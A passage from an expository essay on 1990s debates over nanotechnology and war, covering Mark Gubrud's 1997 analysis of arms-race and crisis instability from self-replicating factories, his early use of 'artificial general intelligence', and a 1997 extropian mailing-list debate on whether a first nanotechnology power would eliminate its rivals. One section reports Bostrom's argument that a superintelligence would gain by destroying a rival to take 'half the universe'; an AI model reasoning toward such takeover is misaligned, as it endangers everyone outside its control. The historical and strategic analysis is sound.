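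In the remaining story, the main competitors in the race are all democracies. An isolated Japan builds the first working device and keeps the method secret. A French laboratory soon follows, then the United States, with Department of Defense funding. The three are longtime allies and none is especially hostile, but trade disputes have soured relations, and each now hides its work to protect its industry. The leading force of 1986 has split into rivals before anyone has built a shield. Military planners in each country find more and more ways for whoever is ahead to disarm all the others in a single safe strike. They believe defences are possible but do not expect to have them in time. The story stops in mid-sentence, with neither negotiations nor weapons development ahead of the other.

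## Gubrud's 1997 argument that armed nanotechnology powers could not coexist safely

In 1997 Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland's physics department, wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. In it he explained why he thought real states would end up in much the same position as the three allies in the unfinished story, who have no quarrel worth a war but whose planners keep finding ways to win one by striking first. Drexler had compared two equal powers to gunmen with weapons drawn, then moved on to shields. Gubrud analysed the standoff itself, using the theory of stability that strategists had developed for nuclear weapons.

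Admiral David Jeremiah had raised the military side of the subject at the previous conference, in Palo Alto in November 1995. Until 1994 he had been vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest post in the American armed forces. Kosal (2010) gives the title of his talk as "Nanotechnology and Global Security". His audience was mostly technical. The conference announcement, *1995 Nanotechnology Conference* (1995), invited chemists, materials scientists, physicists, engineers and computer scientists.

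*Nano-tech*, an article from Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI), quotes two passages from the talk. In one, Jeremiah said that military uses of molecular manufacturing had "even greater potential than nuclear weapons" to change the balance of power. In the other, he worried that ill-informed policymakers would restrict the technology, which might hold back useful commercial work while anyone outside the rules gained "an irrevocable advantage". Drexler had made a similar case against local bans. Gubrud agreed with Jeremiah about the stakes but thought the pursuit of advantage was the main danger.

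### Why several states would arrive together

Gubrud began with American military planners, who expected that one or more "global peer competitors" might appear between 2005 and 2025 and meant to stay ahead by having better technology. The quick victory over Iraq in 1991 had encouraged them. But Iraq had no allies, few resources and weapons a generation old, so Gubrud thought the war was no guide to a fight between equals. He complained that people who imagine future weapons tend to forget that the enemy may have them too.

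Gubrud saw no race to build assemblers in 1997 because nobody was close to building one. He expected a race to start once an assembler seemed about five years of serious effort away. The United States, Japan and Europe would lead it, but countries such as Russia, China, India and Israel would join, since each had a strong technical base, plentiful resources or both.

Gubrud doubted that any state would win this race by much, mainly because of cost. A state that wanted assemblers a few years before its rivals would have to spend far more than one willing to wait. The United States had spent that heavily on the atomic bomb because it faced a compelling threat. Without such a threat, Gubrud thought, sceptical governments would expect early products to fund nanotechnology's development, and an industry that grew this way would probably grow in several countries at once. Countries that could not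 afford a Manhattan Project might then build assemblers soon after the leaders.

If one state did pull far ahead, it would have at most a few years to decide whether to impose a world order or accept a rival. Gubrud doubted that its leaders would use the opportunity. Nuclear weapons would still deter them until nanotechnology was very refined, and a democratic government would probably be unwilling to launch an unprovoked attack on a large country, even if it had already disarmed that country's missiles. Meanwhile, other states would be catching up.

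This seriously challenged Drexler's plan, which relied on a leading force staying ahead and, if necessary, stopping others from catching up. But Gubrud's argument depends more on the leader's reluctance than on the shortness of its lead. If factories can multiply in hours, a few years is plenty of time to build an overwhelming force. Gubrud admitted that a state with a large enough lead could probably disarm every rival, perhaps with few casualties. He thought such a lead implausible, but he expected other governments to fear it anyway, and he considered this fear the strongest reason to expect an arms race.

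### Less trade and more to fight over

Gubrud also expected the technology to create new quarrels. Countries that could make almost everything from local materials would trade less, which would weaken their shared interest in keeping the peace. Machines would do most paid work. He could not say what would replace wages as a way of distributing wealth, and he worried that idle and frightened city populations would turn to demagogues. Poor countries that lived by selling labour or raw materials would depend on the leading powers for access to the new machines. Those powers might demand political loyalty in exchange, which Gubrud compared to a partial return of imperialism.

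At about the same time, molecular manufacturing would make it practical to mine and build on a large scale in the oceans, in Antarctica and in space. Some governments would want to divide these places fairly, and others would claim whatever they reached first and send weapons to defend it. Gubrud considered this the dispute most likely to turn even friendly democracies against each other.

Mike Treder, who co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology with Phoenix, made a similar argument eight years later in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Treder expected many countries to gain economic independence and great military strength at the same time. He did not expect them to settle into a Cold War-style balance, partly because nanotechnology programmes are harder for outsiders to track than nuclear ones.

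The link between trade and peace is weaker than either man's argument required. The European powers traded heavily with each other before 1914 and still went to war. A country that can make what it needs at home also has less reason to conquer its neighbours for oil or ore, and Gubrud wrote that most countries had enough resources for an arsenal many times larger than any in history. His argument about territory is stronger if an arms race has already begun, because a state trying to outbuild a rival can always use more material, even though its civilian economy may have all it can use.

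### Arms-race instability

Cold War strategists asked two separate questions about a confrontation. One was whether building weapons faster than a rival would bring a decisive gain. If it would, each side must hurry, a condition called arms-race instability. If the rival can match any increase and a small lag does no harm, neither side has much reason to rush.

Gubrud thought self-copying factories would virtually guarantee this kind of instability between equals. He pictured basic machines copying themselves, perhaps every fifteen minutes, until they ran short of material or energy. They would then build more specialised machines, which would make the weapons. The whole process might take as little as a day. During the copying stage, a side that started one generation late would have half as many machines as its rival.

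The size of the lead follows from the length of the delay and the doubling time:

lead = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If the machines double in number every fifteen minutes, a side that starts an hour earlier gains four doublings and has sixteen times as many. Gubrud thought that even an advantage of a few to one might assure success in a surprise attack. Drexler had suggested that a lag of a single day could be fatal, but on these figures an hour might be enough.

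But the leader keeps this advantage only while both sides are still growing. Suppose each side starts with one machine and has enough material and energy for 40 doublings, which take ten hours. Suppose also that the follower starts one hour late.

| Time since the leader started | Leader's machines | Follower's machines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16 | 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 5 hours | about 1 million | about 66,000 | 16 to 1 |
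| 10 hours | about 1.1 trillion (limit) | about 69 billion | 16 to 1 |
| 10½ hours | about 1.1 trillion | about 275 billion | 4 to 1 |
| 11 hours | about 1.1 trillion | about 1.1 trillion (limit) | 1 to 1 |

In the first hours the leader has many times more machines than the follower, but hardly anything to fight with. An hour after the leader reaches its limit, the follower has caught up. To benefit from its head start, the leader must turn its machines into weapons and attack before then. The head start may decide the war if an attack takes minutes to organise, but it is useless if an attack takes a week. A leader that hid its build-up for ten hours would be at full strength before its rival had made a single copy.

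The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. With Drexler's estimate of about 10,000 seconds, an hour's head start gives a lead of only 1.3 to 1, and a state would need about eleven hours to gain a lead of sixteen to one. If the first factories took a week to double, an hour's head start would give a lead of less than half of one per cent. Gubrud expected early systems to be slower and to need special materials and facilities such as vats of fluid. A short head start is therefore most alarming with mature technology, which several states might have years after the first assembler.

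Gubrud knew that the race would slow when matter and energy ran short, perhaps within hours, but he did not think it would stop. Each side would keep redesigning its forces to beat the other's and would try to seize more material from the oceans and space. The two sides would not really be equal, either. If one side's machines doubled every fifteen minutes and the other's every sixteen, the faster side would have twice as many after four hours, even if both had started together.

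The limit on resources can even make an attack more tempting. Gubrud imagined a weaker state that starts building early and in secret because it knows it will lose a long race. When its rival finds out and begins to build, the weaker state must either attack while it is ahead or lose its advantage. The stronger state may likewise see a reason to attack a fast-growing competitor before it catches up.

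### Crisis instability at sea and in orbit

The strategists also asked whether striking first in a crisis would bring a large advantage. If so, the situation has crisis instability, and either side may attack mainly because it fears that the other is about to.

During the Cold War, submarines reduced this danger. A missile submarine could hide in the ocean and fire back after its country was attacked, so neither superpower could expect to escape retaliation. Gubrud thought that molecular manufacturing would end this protection, because a state could fill the sea with tiny sensors and find anything as large as a submarine. After a long build-up, the sea would also contain enormous numbers of small weapons. Both sides' weapons would be mixed together, since nobody owns the open ocean.

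Forces mixed together in this way are very vulnerable to surprise attack. The attacker can send all its units a coded order in advance to fire at the same instant. The victim's units may have instructions to fire back automatically, but news of the attack cannot reach them faster than light, and in practice it will take longer. As both sides add weapons, the average distance between enemies shrinks, so each weapon needs less time to hit its target, while the warning still has as far to travel.

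The effect is greatest in orbit, where some weapons might strike at or near the speed of light. Gubrud gave no figures, but a laser beam crosses 300 metres in a millionth of a second, while a warning to friendly forces 3,000 kilometres away takes at least a hundredth of a second, ten thousand times as long. A real laser would also need time to aim and burn through its target, but so would any weapon used to fire back.

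Land borders would be dangerous for a similar reason. Faster missiles just across a frontier could do terrible damage in the first minutes of a war, and a government that expected such an attack might prefer to strike first. Gubrud expected states to build underground defences to stop an enemy from tunnelling beneath them with explosives. But home territory would give a defender some depth, so the time to respond would not shrink towards zero as it would where opposing forces mingled.

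That difference limits what a surprise attack could achieve. An attacker might destroy every enemy device in orbit and at sea but still face the forces that the enemy kept at home. Gubrud recognised that a commander might therefore hope to confine a war to the contested zones, but he thought it more likely that a confrontation on such a scale would escalate out of control. He may be right, but this is a judgement about how people behave in crises rather than a consequence of the speed of light. The same reasoning suggests a fairly direct remedy of keeping the two sides' weapons apart.

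Gubrud drew his evidence of how such crises develop from the years between the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Ballistic missiles arrived at the end of this period and cut warning times to minutes. American planners had to assume that Soviet missiles could destroy their bombers before takeoff, which was why missiles in Cuba seemed to matter so much. The danger eased as both governments accepted that neither could win a nuclear war. Gubrud feared that nanotechnology would bring several changes as disruptive as the ballistic missile in quick succession, leaving governments no time to adjust to any of them. Some of the weapons might exist only as designs ready for a factory to build, so rivals would have to guess the strength of an arsenal that nobody had yet made.

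### Nuclear weapons in a nanotechnology arms race

Gubrud thought nuclear deterrence, which might keep the two kinds of instability from leading to a great war, would last for some time but could eventually fail. Assembler-built machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population, perhaps within days. Huge numbers of cheap interceptors could shoot down many of the missiles in a limited attack. Sabotage devices the size of small insects could enter an enemy's bases and disable its weapons at a prearranged time. Governments had learned to tolerate spying in peacetime, but a country that discovered these devices might get no further warning before it lost its arsenal.

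Gubrud pointed out that all this assumed one side advanced while the other stood still. A nuclear power that felt threatened could hide its weapons better or make more of them. He estimated that the United States could build hundreds of thousands of warheads with ordinary technology, and thought molecular manufacturing could raise the number into the millions. Radiation would probably damage nanomachines badly, so states might also build weapons to make whole regions radioactive. He described the outcome as a new balance of terror, far worse than the old one and perhaps still unstable.

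Gubrud's analysis supports a weaker conclusion than his claim at the end of the paper that "deterrence will become obsolete". Shelters and interceptors might let a state survive a limited nuclear attack, but an opponent that noticed them could make its attack much larger. Whether deterrence failed would then depend on how fast each side could build, and a state that built slowly but had many warheads might remain dangerous for years.

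Umbrello and Baum (2018) later took a more hopeful view of the military consequences. They assessed the effects of atomically precise manufacturing in fields ranging from the environment to space travel, and counted nuclear disarmament as a benefit. The military harm they identified was violence by rogue actors, which hardly concerned Gubrud. He thought a germ could be programmed to kill people with particular genes, but that it would endanger its makers and be useless against an enemy whose machines did the fighting. Those are good reasons for a military to ignore such a weapon, but they might not deter a terrorist.

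### The same dilemma without assemblers

Gubrud wrote that most of this argument would still apply if assemblers proved impossible but engineers built sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence. In the Cold War, states' dependence on people had limited how fast they could arm. Engineers and factory workers got tired, made mistakes and went home at night, and citizens sometimes refused to support a war or pay for an arms race. If computers could do all the work, a government could expand its forces without waiting for workers or persuading citizens. It could add workers by copying software instead of educating people for twenty years.

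A fully automated industry could also replicate itself by making its own machines, though Gubrud expected ordinary factories to do this much more slowly than molecular ones. By the formula above, a longer doubling time would make a short head start less valuable, so artificial intelligence alone should produce milder arms-race instability. He thought its limits would still lie well beyond anything in past wars.

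Gubrud most feared that assemblers would arrive with or after advanced artificial intelligence. AI systems could then do the design work needed to take the first assembler to full-scale production before governments understood what was happening. If assemblers came early, people would have more time to adjust to factories that copy themselves. Yudkowsky later wanted AI to come first, but he hoped for a benevolent intelligence, while Gubrud assumed that rival states would own the machines and use them against each other.

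In this part of the paper, and in his conference abstract, Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence", now the usual name for a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could replace people in almost any industrial or military task. They would not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. His definition is now one of the standard ones, and *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes it in a survey of the term's meanings.

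*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) instead credits the term "artificial general intelligence" to the researchers Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss, saying they coined it in 2002 for the title of a book. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalled that he and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin had wanted something less provocative than "Real AI" and that Legg suggested the new name. A few years later somebody showed him Gubrud's paper. Goertzel acknowledged that it came first and asked readers to tell him of any earlier use. Gubrud's use is still the earliest known, but the term spread through Goertzel, who had not heard it from Gubrud. Because the words combine fairly naturally, somebody else may have used the term before 1997.

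### From open factories to a single security system

Gubrud argued that arms control depends above all on the will to control dangerous weapons and to cooperate, and that governments with that will could do a great deal. He acknowledged that a complete ban on using assemblers or tiny components in weapons was easy to dismiss as impractical and impossible to verify. Drexler had rejected a worldwide ban partly on such grounds. Gubrud most feared the quantity of weapons that states might build, and he thought inspectors could check for that. Governments could agree not to produce huge arsenals or prepare the facilities for them, and could let their treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on their territory, an arrangement he called voluntary transparency.

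Arms control would be difficult to verify because a country with no arsenal might build one quickly. Inspectors could give useful warning if factories needed large tanks, special materials and conspicuous supplies of energy, as Gubrud expected of the early ones. He thought later systems would take their materials from the surroundings and build whatever facilities they needed, so inspectors could conclude much less from finding nothing. This is a strong argument for his advice to set up controls early, while nations were at peace. He regretted that arms control has no natural supporters except a public afraid of war, and that the public is least afraid when agreements are easiest to make.

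Gubrud's most urgent new proposal was a worldwide treaty forbidding states to place or test destructive devices in orbit or to target objects in space from the ground. The United States had recently tested a ground-based laser against a satellite, which appalled him. The treaty would cover space, where he thought a surprise attack would be most tempting, and states could adopt it without first agreeing on whether assemblers were possible. He also wanted states to settle the law on space and sea resources before anyone could exploit them.

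Gubrud also wanted complete nuclear disarmament, even though he had argued that nuclear weapons might restrain nanotechnology powers. He saw no excuse for leaving civilisation exposed to nuclear weapons when the major powers had no serious quarrel. The inspections and military cooperation that disarmament required would also teach governments to trust each other. But if states gave up their warheads while still hostile, they would lose one of the few things that might make a government hesitate during a nanotechnology arms race.

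In the end Gubrud thought states would need an integrated international security system, "in effect a single global regime". They would build it through shared laws and norms while keeping their own local laws and customs. He did not want a world government that could become a tyranny.

Gubrud warned in his abstract that such arrangements would need "unprecedented levels of cooperation and restraint" and would tend to collapse if nations kept threatening each other. In the paper he added that even an ordinary confrontation, with threats but no fighting, would probably make states withdraw from a weak system during a serious crisis. The system would have to survive such crises, and by his account of replicating factories, it might have little time to respond.

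One member might start an illegal build-up with machines that double every fifteen minutes. If monitors raised the alarm and the other members started building within fifteen minutes, the cheat would gain a lead of two to one. If they took an hour, the lead would be sixteen to one. Governments would therefore have to respond almost automatically, and a false alarm could start the race they were trying to prevent. If the machines took days or weeks to double, governments could investigate and negotiate first. A security system of this kind looks much more workable for slow, early factories than for the mature ones that worried Gubrud most.

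The members could also keep a joint force strong enough to defeat any member that cheated. Gubrud mentioned collective security and limits on national forces, but did not say who would command them. If the forces stayed under national command, a crisis might divide them. If a central body controlled an overwhelming force, the members might keep their own schools, courts and taxes, but they could no longer resist that body if someone seized control of it. Gubrud's distinction between a security system and a world government barely addresses this danger.

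His hope therefore rested on states giving up threats before the technology matured, and he thought assemblers might arrive within the first few decades of the new century. France and Germany had made such a change. They fought three wars between 1870 and 1945, and a generation later neither planned seriously for another. But they had American protection and a common enemy, and the great powers as a group have never done the same. Jeremiah's warning about those outside the rules also applies, since a single major power that refused to join could force the members to choose between arming against it and trying to stop it. Gubrud, who later worked on the details of arms control with the German physicist Jürgen Altmann, offered no plan in 1997 for bringing such a power in.

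## The 1997 extropian debate over whether the first nanotechnology power would rule the world

Gubrud expected several states to build assemblers at about the same time, and doubted that a state with a long lead would use that lead to disarm the others. Members of the extropian mailing list argued over both judgements in August and September of 1997. They wrote quickly and some changed their minds during the debate, so their messages are best read as tentative views.

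The debate began when Bostrom (1997), then at the London School of Economics, asked in *Hanson antiproliferation method?* how best to deal with the spread of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The title refers to a method Bostrom hoped Robin Hanson would suggest, since the subject was close to Hanson's expertise. Hanson is not known to have replied.

Bostrom feared that early nanotechnology might be able to kill all intelligent life before many people had settled in space. He had heard people defend everyone's right to own a nuclear bomb, which he thought absurd. One bomb could kill more than a million people, and more than one owner in a million would probably use it, so if everyone owned one, the bombs used would be enough to kill everybody. He suggested world government as a possible answer and asked whether anyone had a better one.

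Several members doubted that any government could control nanotechnology weapons. Dan Clemmensen thought, as Drexler had, that they would be much harder to control than nuclear ones. The only way he could think of to stop them was to spy on the whole population with nanomachines, and he was not sure that this would work. Anders Sandberg thought such efforts would produce a growing police state that still missed some hobbyist in a basement. Eric Watt Forste observed that most serious fighting now took place in civil wars, which a world government seemed no better able to prevent. Bostrom was willing to accept a very inefficient world government if it reduced the risk of annihilation, and he hoped that it might at least delay destructive replicators until defences were ready.

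Sandberg said that in a world with nanotechnology he would rather invest in several active shields and make them slightly different from everybody else's, presumably so that an attacker who beat one would not beat them all. Bostrom asked if anyone had studied whether shields would work. Within three days of Bostrom's first message, the thread had a new name, "Goo prophylaxis".

On 3 September Bostrom (1997), in *Goo prophylaxis*, listed four points on which he thought the members had nearly agreed. The next day he reworded them and added a fifth. The revised list ran roughly as follows:

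1. If research continues, somebody will probably develop molecular nanotechnology, including general assemblers.
2. No large part of the Earth can be left without an immune system against hostile replicators.
3. Without a global immune system, humanity would soon die out if most people could make their own nanomachines.
4. Ethics aside, a nanotechnology power that was able to eliminate its competitors would gain more than it lost by doing so.
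5. Accidental gray goo is a fairly mild danger compared with replicators built as weapons.

Sandberg complained that the list was biased towards Bostrom's own opinions. Bostrom joked that he had wanted a consensus of the wise, meaning people who mostly agreed with him. Damien Sullivan, who posted from a Caltech address, rejected or doubted all four of the original points. Most of the objections concerned how sudden the leader's advantage would be, whether attack beats defence, and whether a single madman could destroy everyone.

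### How sudden the lead would be

Sullivan saw no reason to assume that anyone could build Drexler's machines. He thought replacing the random drift of molecules with rigid machinery would be a big step, even before engineers worked out how to control and power it. Curt Adams, whose replies Forrest Bishop collected in a digest of the thread, expected somebody to develop molecular replicators better than existing life but considered it an open question whether they would be machines of Drexler's kind.

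Carl Feynman, an engineer and the son of the physicist Richard Feynman, accepted Bostrom's first point but thought development would be far too slow to take the world by surprise. In an early message to *Goo prophylaxis*, Feynman (1997) ranked nanotechnologies by the stiffness of their materials. Life is at the soft end, because protein is chemically similar to nylon and about as stiff, and Drexler's diamond-like machines are at the other end. A stiffer assembler can place atoms more precisely and build with stiffer, more tightly bonded materials. Engineers would therefore have to progress from protein to something like Kevlar, then to materials resembling quartz, sapphire and finally diamond.

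Feynman estimated that each step would take thousands of "genius-years", meaning years of work by good scientists and engineers. Each step would also lead to useful products. By the time somebody had diamond weapons, the world would have years of experience fighting with the earlier kinds.

When Bostrom asked why the steps should be so hard, Feynman answered from engineering experience. The simplest self-reproducing organism he knew of, a bacterium, seemed to need about a million bits of information, roughly as much as a car or a medium-sized program. IBM's OS/360, the first program he knew of that was longer than this, had taken 5,000 person-years. He argued that simulation would not solve the problem, because real conditions always bring surprises. Test code made up 26 per cent of the software project he was working on, and he still expected bugs. Drexler and Merkle had worked for years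 and designed some bearings, a transmission and a few other parts, and Feynman joked that at that rate a complete assembler would take about a thousand years.

Bostrom suspected that a crude replicator would be much easier to design than an efficient one. He pointed to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, in which people had built a universal computer by combining identical parts into larger identical parts. Feynman replied that the grid is a perfect world, where nothing interferes from outside, and that one wrong cell would destroy any design he had seen. A real replicator must also last long enough, on average, to make a copy. He was willing to believe that a machine living in a sterile tank of pure chemicals could be cruder, but thought such a machine would matter much less.

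Bostrom replied that a state able to make unlimited military equipment in large tanks, practically for free, would have an immense advantage even if none of its machines could survive outdoors. This was one of his best replies, because it meant that most of the military argument did not depend on a self-sufficient replicator, although the first assembler would be no easier to build.

Bostrom argued that slow progress might not prevent a decisive lead, because one small step between two generations of the technology might bring a huge military gain, and the leader would work as hard to stay ahead as the others worked to catch up. Feynman answered that followers have the advantage of knowing roughly what works. In 1940 every government had to guess which new weapons would succeed. Germany put vast effort into ballistic missiles and rocket planes, while Britain and America worked on atomic bombs,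 radar and codebreaking machines. Once the Americans had used their bomb, the Soviet Union knew what to work on and caught up quickly despite its ruined economy. Sullivan added that the trailing laboratories could pool their work and wipe out the lead.

Bostrom granted that followers would learn something but distinguished between knowing what to build and knowing how to build it. He also argued that as design became faster, a constant gap in time would become a growing gap in technology. The Soviet example is also weak reassurance, because spies had given the Soviet programme much more than a vague idea of what worked, and it still took four years.

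Bostrom asked what would happen if a machine intelligence that could do a thousand genius-years of work in a short time arrived before nanotechnology or early in its development. Feynman "entirely" agreed that nanotechnology would then mature almost at once. His case for a gradual race therefore depended on human engineers doing the work.

Mark Grant thought the prediction was familiar. He imagined someone on an extropian list in 1937 declaring that the first nuclear power would surely rule the world, and someone in 1337 saying the same of the first gunpowder power. In practice, he argued, a balance of power soon forms if several groups can develop the new weapon. Yudkowsky replied that nanotechnology could subdue an enemy within days, which gunpowder never could. Nuclear weapons could have done it, he wrote, "but we didn't." If he was right, the nuclear case is poor evidence that a leader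 would be unable to take over, but it is some evidence that a leader might choose not to. Bostrom's forecast required a leader both able and willing to take over.

### Whether attack beats defence

Bostrom originally argued that an immune system would have to be global to work. Feynman said instead that no large area should be without one, and he could easily imagine several that overlapped. Adams said that his own immune system worked "quite nicely". He expected any defence to fail at some point, and if there were only one, everybody would fall with it. Another member argued that if everyone made their own nanomachines, the machines would together form the global immune system, and that the alternative was a central one that nobody on the mailing list should want.

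Bostrom accepted much of this. His revised wording allowed for one system or many, as long as they covered nearly all the Earth. The members who wanted private shields had therefore won the argument about ownership, at least on paper, but they still disagreed about coverage. Sandberg thought local systems could protect whatever was inside them and leave the rest of the biosphere unprotected, so the world might divide into "islands".

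Yudkowsky thought such islands would fall to what he called destruction by induction. If hostile machines surround a city and can always destroy its outermost layer, even while losing as much material as the city does, they can repeat the attack until nothing remains. A city with one tenth as much material as its attackers would be gone while they still had nine tenths of theirs. Yudkowsky added that no rigid shell can withstand every explosion, and that a nuclear blast could stir a soft layer of defending machines into the much larger mass of attackers.

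The same reasoning helps the defenders when they surround the attackers. A few hostile replicators that land in well-defended territory are the island, and the defenders can sacrifice much of their own material to eliminate them. Yudkowsky thought the outcome depended on who already held the surrounding area. He argued that defenders must never let the attackers become a "sea", and that if anyone released nanotechnology on Earth, defences would have to be everywhere, including the air, the water and the planet's molten core.

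Sandberg thought defence was easier. He sketched a city divided into compartments by diamond walls, with fine channels in the walls to detect anything that broke in. An infected compartment could turn itself into a solid block, like a scar. Simple "antibodies" would bind the invaders into useless clumps. The city could make the antibodies quickly because they would not have to reproduce, break through walls or defend themselves.

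Yudkowsky admitted that it should be easier to make a mass inert than to keep it active, but argued that the attackers could use antibodies too, and could set off the city's detectors everywhere at once until they were useless. Neither man had figures to settle the matter. Yudkowsky based part of his picture of the fighting on the Game of Life, where a single stray particle can ruin an enormous structure, though he acknowledged that real molecules are far more robust.

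Energy would also limit the attackers. In an exchange that Bostrom quoted, Sandberg noted that living things are the main store of energy-rich chemicals on the Earth's surface, and that sunlight supplies no more than about 1,000 watts per square metre. Replicators that tried to feed on rock would grow slowly. Sullivan doubted that huge numbers of machines could beat a city full of engineers. He argued that a city that survived the first wave could use the wreckage as raw material and would improve its defences much faster than mindless machines could improve their attacks. He also expected the first nanomachines to be nearly pure carbon and therefore flammable. Grant pointed out that living bodies had survived for billions of years surrounded by microbes.

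Bostrom retreated to the claim that an island could not hold out "in the long run", because the sea would eventually reach whatever level of technology it needed. Sullivan was baffled by the idea that mindless machines would reach a level of technology. Someone would have to keep improving them, and would probably have fewer engineers than the cities under attack. Bostrom's claim is more plausible for a war against a rival state than for a weapon that a fanatic has released and left to run.

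### Whether one madman is enough

The programmer Hal Finney believed that most people would not destroy the world if they could, but that if everyone could, somebody would. Yudkowsky compared three or four nanotechnology powers to the existing nuclear powers, though perhaps more stable or less stable depending on how well a first strike would work. He thought that with more than a hundred, "We'd be doomed."

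The argument has a simple mathematical form. If each of *n* holders has the same independent chance *p* of launching an attack, then

P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each holder has a one in a million chance of attacking, which is Bostrom's figure, the chance of an attack is one in ten thousand with a hundred holders and 63 per cent with a million. With ten million, an attack is practically certain. His figure therefore supports the fear of giving the technology to everybody, but falls far short of supporting Yudkowsky's conclusion about a hundred holders. For a hundred holders to reach 63 per cent, each would need about a one in a hundred chance of attacking. That may be realistic for hostile governments in a crisis, but the danger would then come more from ordinary rivalry than from madness.

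The formula gives the chance of an attack, but an attack would lead to extinction only if the defences failed. Most objections to Bostrom's third point were about this step from attack to extinction. Forste would agree only that widespread nanotechnology might raise the chance of extinction. Adams thought that present forms of life would die out but that life modified with nanotechnology might survive. Bishop regarded replicators as a form of life and thought that people making their own might just as easily start a "New Cambrian Explosion", named after the period when most of the main groups of animals first appeared.

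Sandberg also worried about the effects of fear, arguing that people overestimate the risk of huge disasters and turn to authoritarian solutions when frightened. Bostrom thought this was only partly true, because people underestimate the very largest disasters by treating them as merely huge. Sandberg was not sure there was much evidence for that and asked to be proved wrong.

Sullivan complained that Bostrom kept changing the scenario from a lone fanatic to a war between nations. Bostrom replied that the members were discussing several scenarios at once. He said the fanatic would be dangerous only if nanotechnology became available to everyone, and that they had to consider what the big institutions leading the field would do with it before then.

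His fifth point was less controversial. Yudkowsky had already called gray goo overrated, because industry could manage without self-copying machines. Ten machines could build an eleventh by following broadcast instructions, and he did not mind if this slowed growth. Bostrom had suggested designing machines so that a mutation or two would stop them working. Although such precautions prevent accidents, they would not stop a person who wanted the machines to spread. Forste (1997) thought in *Goo prophylaxis* that this person would turn to biology first. He expected accidents with biological weapons, perhaps killing millions, long before nanotechnology became a serious threat. He also complained that some members seemed to be enjoying the imagined disasters.

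### Whether the leader would strike

Bostrom's fourth point was that a power without ethical motives would benefit from eliminating its rivals. He left open whether the first power would lack such motives. Separately, he thought it "rather likely" that the first power would in fact eliminate its competitors. He did not say that this would be good. When Grant put him on the side of the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs everyone it meets, Bostrom replied that he had taken no side and was discussing what was likely to happen, "not, what would be nicest".

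Bostrom considered two superintelligences, one of which had refused to merge with the other. Destroying the rival would use up some resources for a short time, might cause damage and would end any chance of trade. In return, he argued, the winner would get all of the reachable universe instead of half and would never have to fear an attack from the rival.

Feynman and Forste objected that this ignored comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Finney thought the principle did not apply, because a conqueror would take over the rival's resources and could run them more efficiently than any master runs slaves. He was right about the economics, since comparative advantage shows that trading is better than not trading, but not that it is better than conquest. Bishop added that conquest would destroy irreplaceable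 information, but Bostrom found this argument unconvincing.

Feynman's other, stronger objection was that nanotechnology would make conquest easier but the spoils less valuable, since a power that wanted raw materials could go to the asteroids. An attacker's enemies would also have at least nuclear weapons, and perhaps nanotechnology only one generation behind its own. Bostrom conceded that nuclear weapons would probably deter an attack in the early stages, but he told Feynman to forget about the Earth, because "what is at stake is half the universe".

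Peter McCluskey pointed out that an attacker could not be sure of winning. A failed strike might leave a powerful opponent with more reason to destroy the attacker, and neither side could know what defences the other had hidden. How much this risk matters depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose that an attacker loses everything if it fails, but would keep half the universe in peace if it did not strike. If it values the whole universe twice as much as half, as Bostrom assumed, a strike is worthwhile when the chance of success is above one half. If it considers half a universe 99 per cent as good as a whole one, the chance must be above 99 per cent. Fear of a later attack by the rival would lower both thresholds. Bostrom's assumption may suit a machine built to maximise something, but a government seems unlikely to reason that way.

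Sullivan doubted that a nanotechnology laboratory would know what to do with a conquered world. Its staff might be able to copy an aeroplane but not modify one, and they would have nobody to ask when they fell ill. If they waited until they had learned enough, other laboratories would have caught up.

Finney made the main ethical objection. He pointed to the years after 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs and could have attacked the Soviet Union. Holding back had led to the Cold War and decades more of Soviet rule. But the Soviet Union had eventually fallen apart, and Finney thought the world was probably better off than it would have been after fifty years of peace imposed by American nuclear weapons. Most ethical systems condemn such attacks, which he took as a sign that those systems contain some lesson from experience.

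Finney thought one lesson might be that an attack leaves survivors who hate the attacker and eventually strike back, but he admitted that nanotechnology might leave no survivors. He put more weight on what the attack would do to the attacker. A United States that had used nuclear weapons on Japan and then on Russia might have found it easier to use them on China, Vietnam or Cuba, and to crush protests at home. A nanotechnology power that had killed everyone else might begin to see enemies among its own parts and allow no variation in them. It could become a nearly mindless plague spreading through space. Finney called his argument "pretty fuzzy".

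Bostrom agreed that this would be a very bad outcome. He answered that traditional ethics had developed in very different circumstances, and that the mathematician John von Neumann had wanted to strike the Soviet Union first. He was not sure what would have been best, and thought the world might have escaped a third world war by sheer luck. Bishop suggested that American military pressure had prolonged Soviet rule by giving the government an excuse for repression.

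In the same reply, Bostrom proposed letting everyone willing to cooperate join the dominant power. He hoped this would include most of the world, "perhaps excluding some rogue states and possibly China". The coalition would have to force the remaining states to cooperate or disarm. It would break up their armed forces and prevent them from ever obtaining dangerous nanotechnology, but it would not kill their people. Bostrom counted any group with the same goals as one power, so the coalition could contain many nations. He later used the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level.

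Sullivan asked why the coalition should not use its miraculous technology to deliver wealth directly to the people of those states. Bostrom's plan also had the same problem as Drexler's, because it would alarm any government on the list of exceptions.

### Uploading everyone, or evacuating the Earth

Bostrom and Yudkowsky each described a way for people to remain free after nanotechnology arrived. Bostrom had previously thought this impossible. The scheme he called the "Safe Libertarian Future" begins with people who value freedom above everything else but realise that some mad person will design a "doomsday virus" if everyone is free to use nanotechnology. They decide to upload themselves, transferring their minds to a computer, where they will live in a virtual world.

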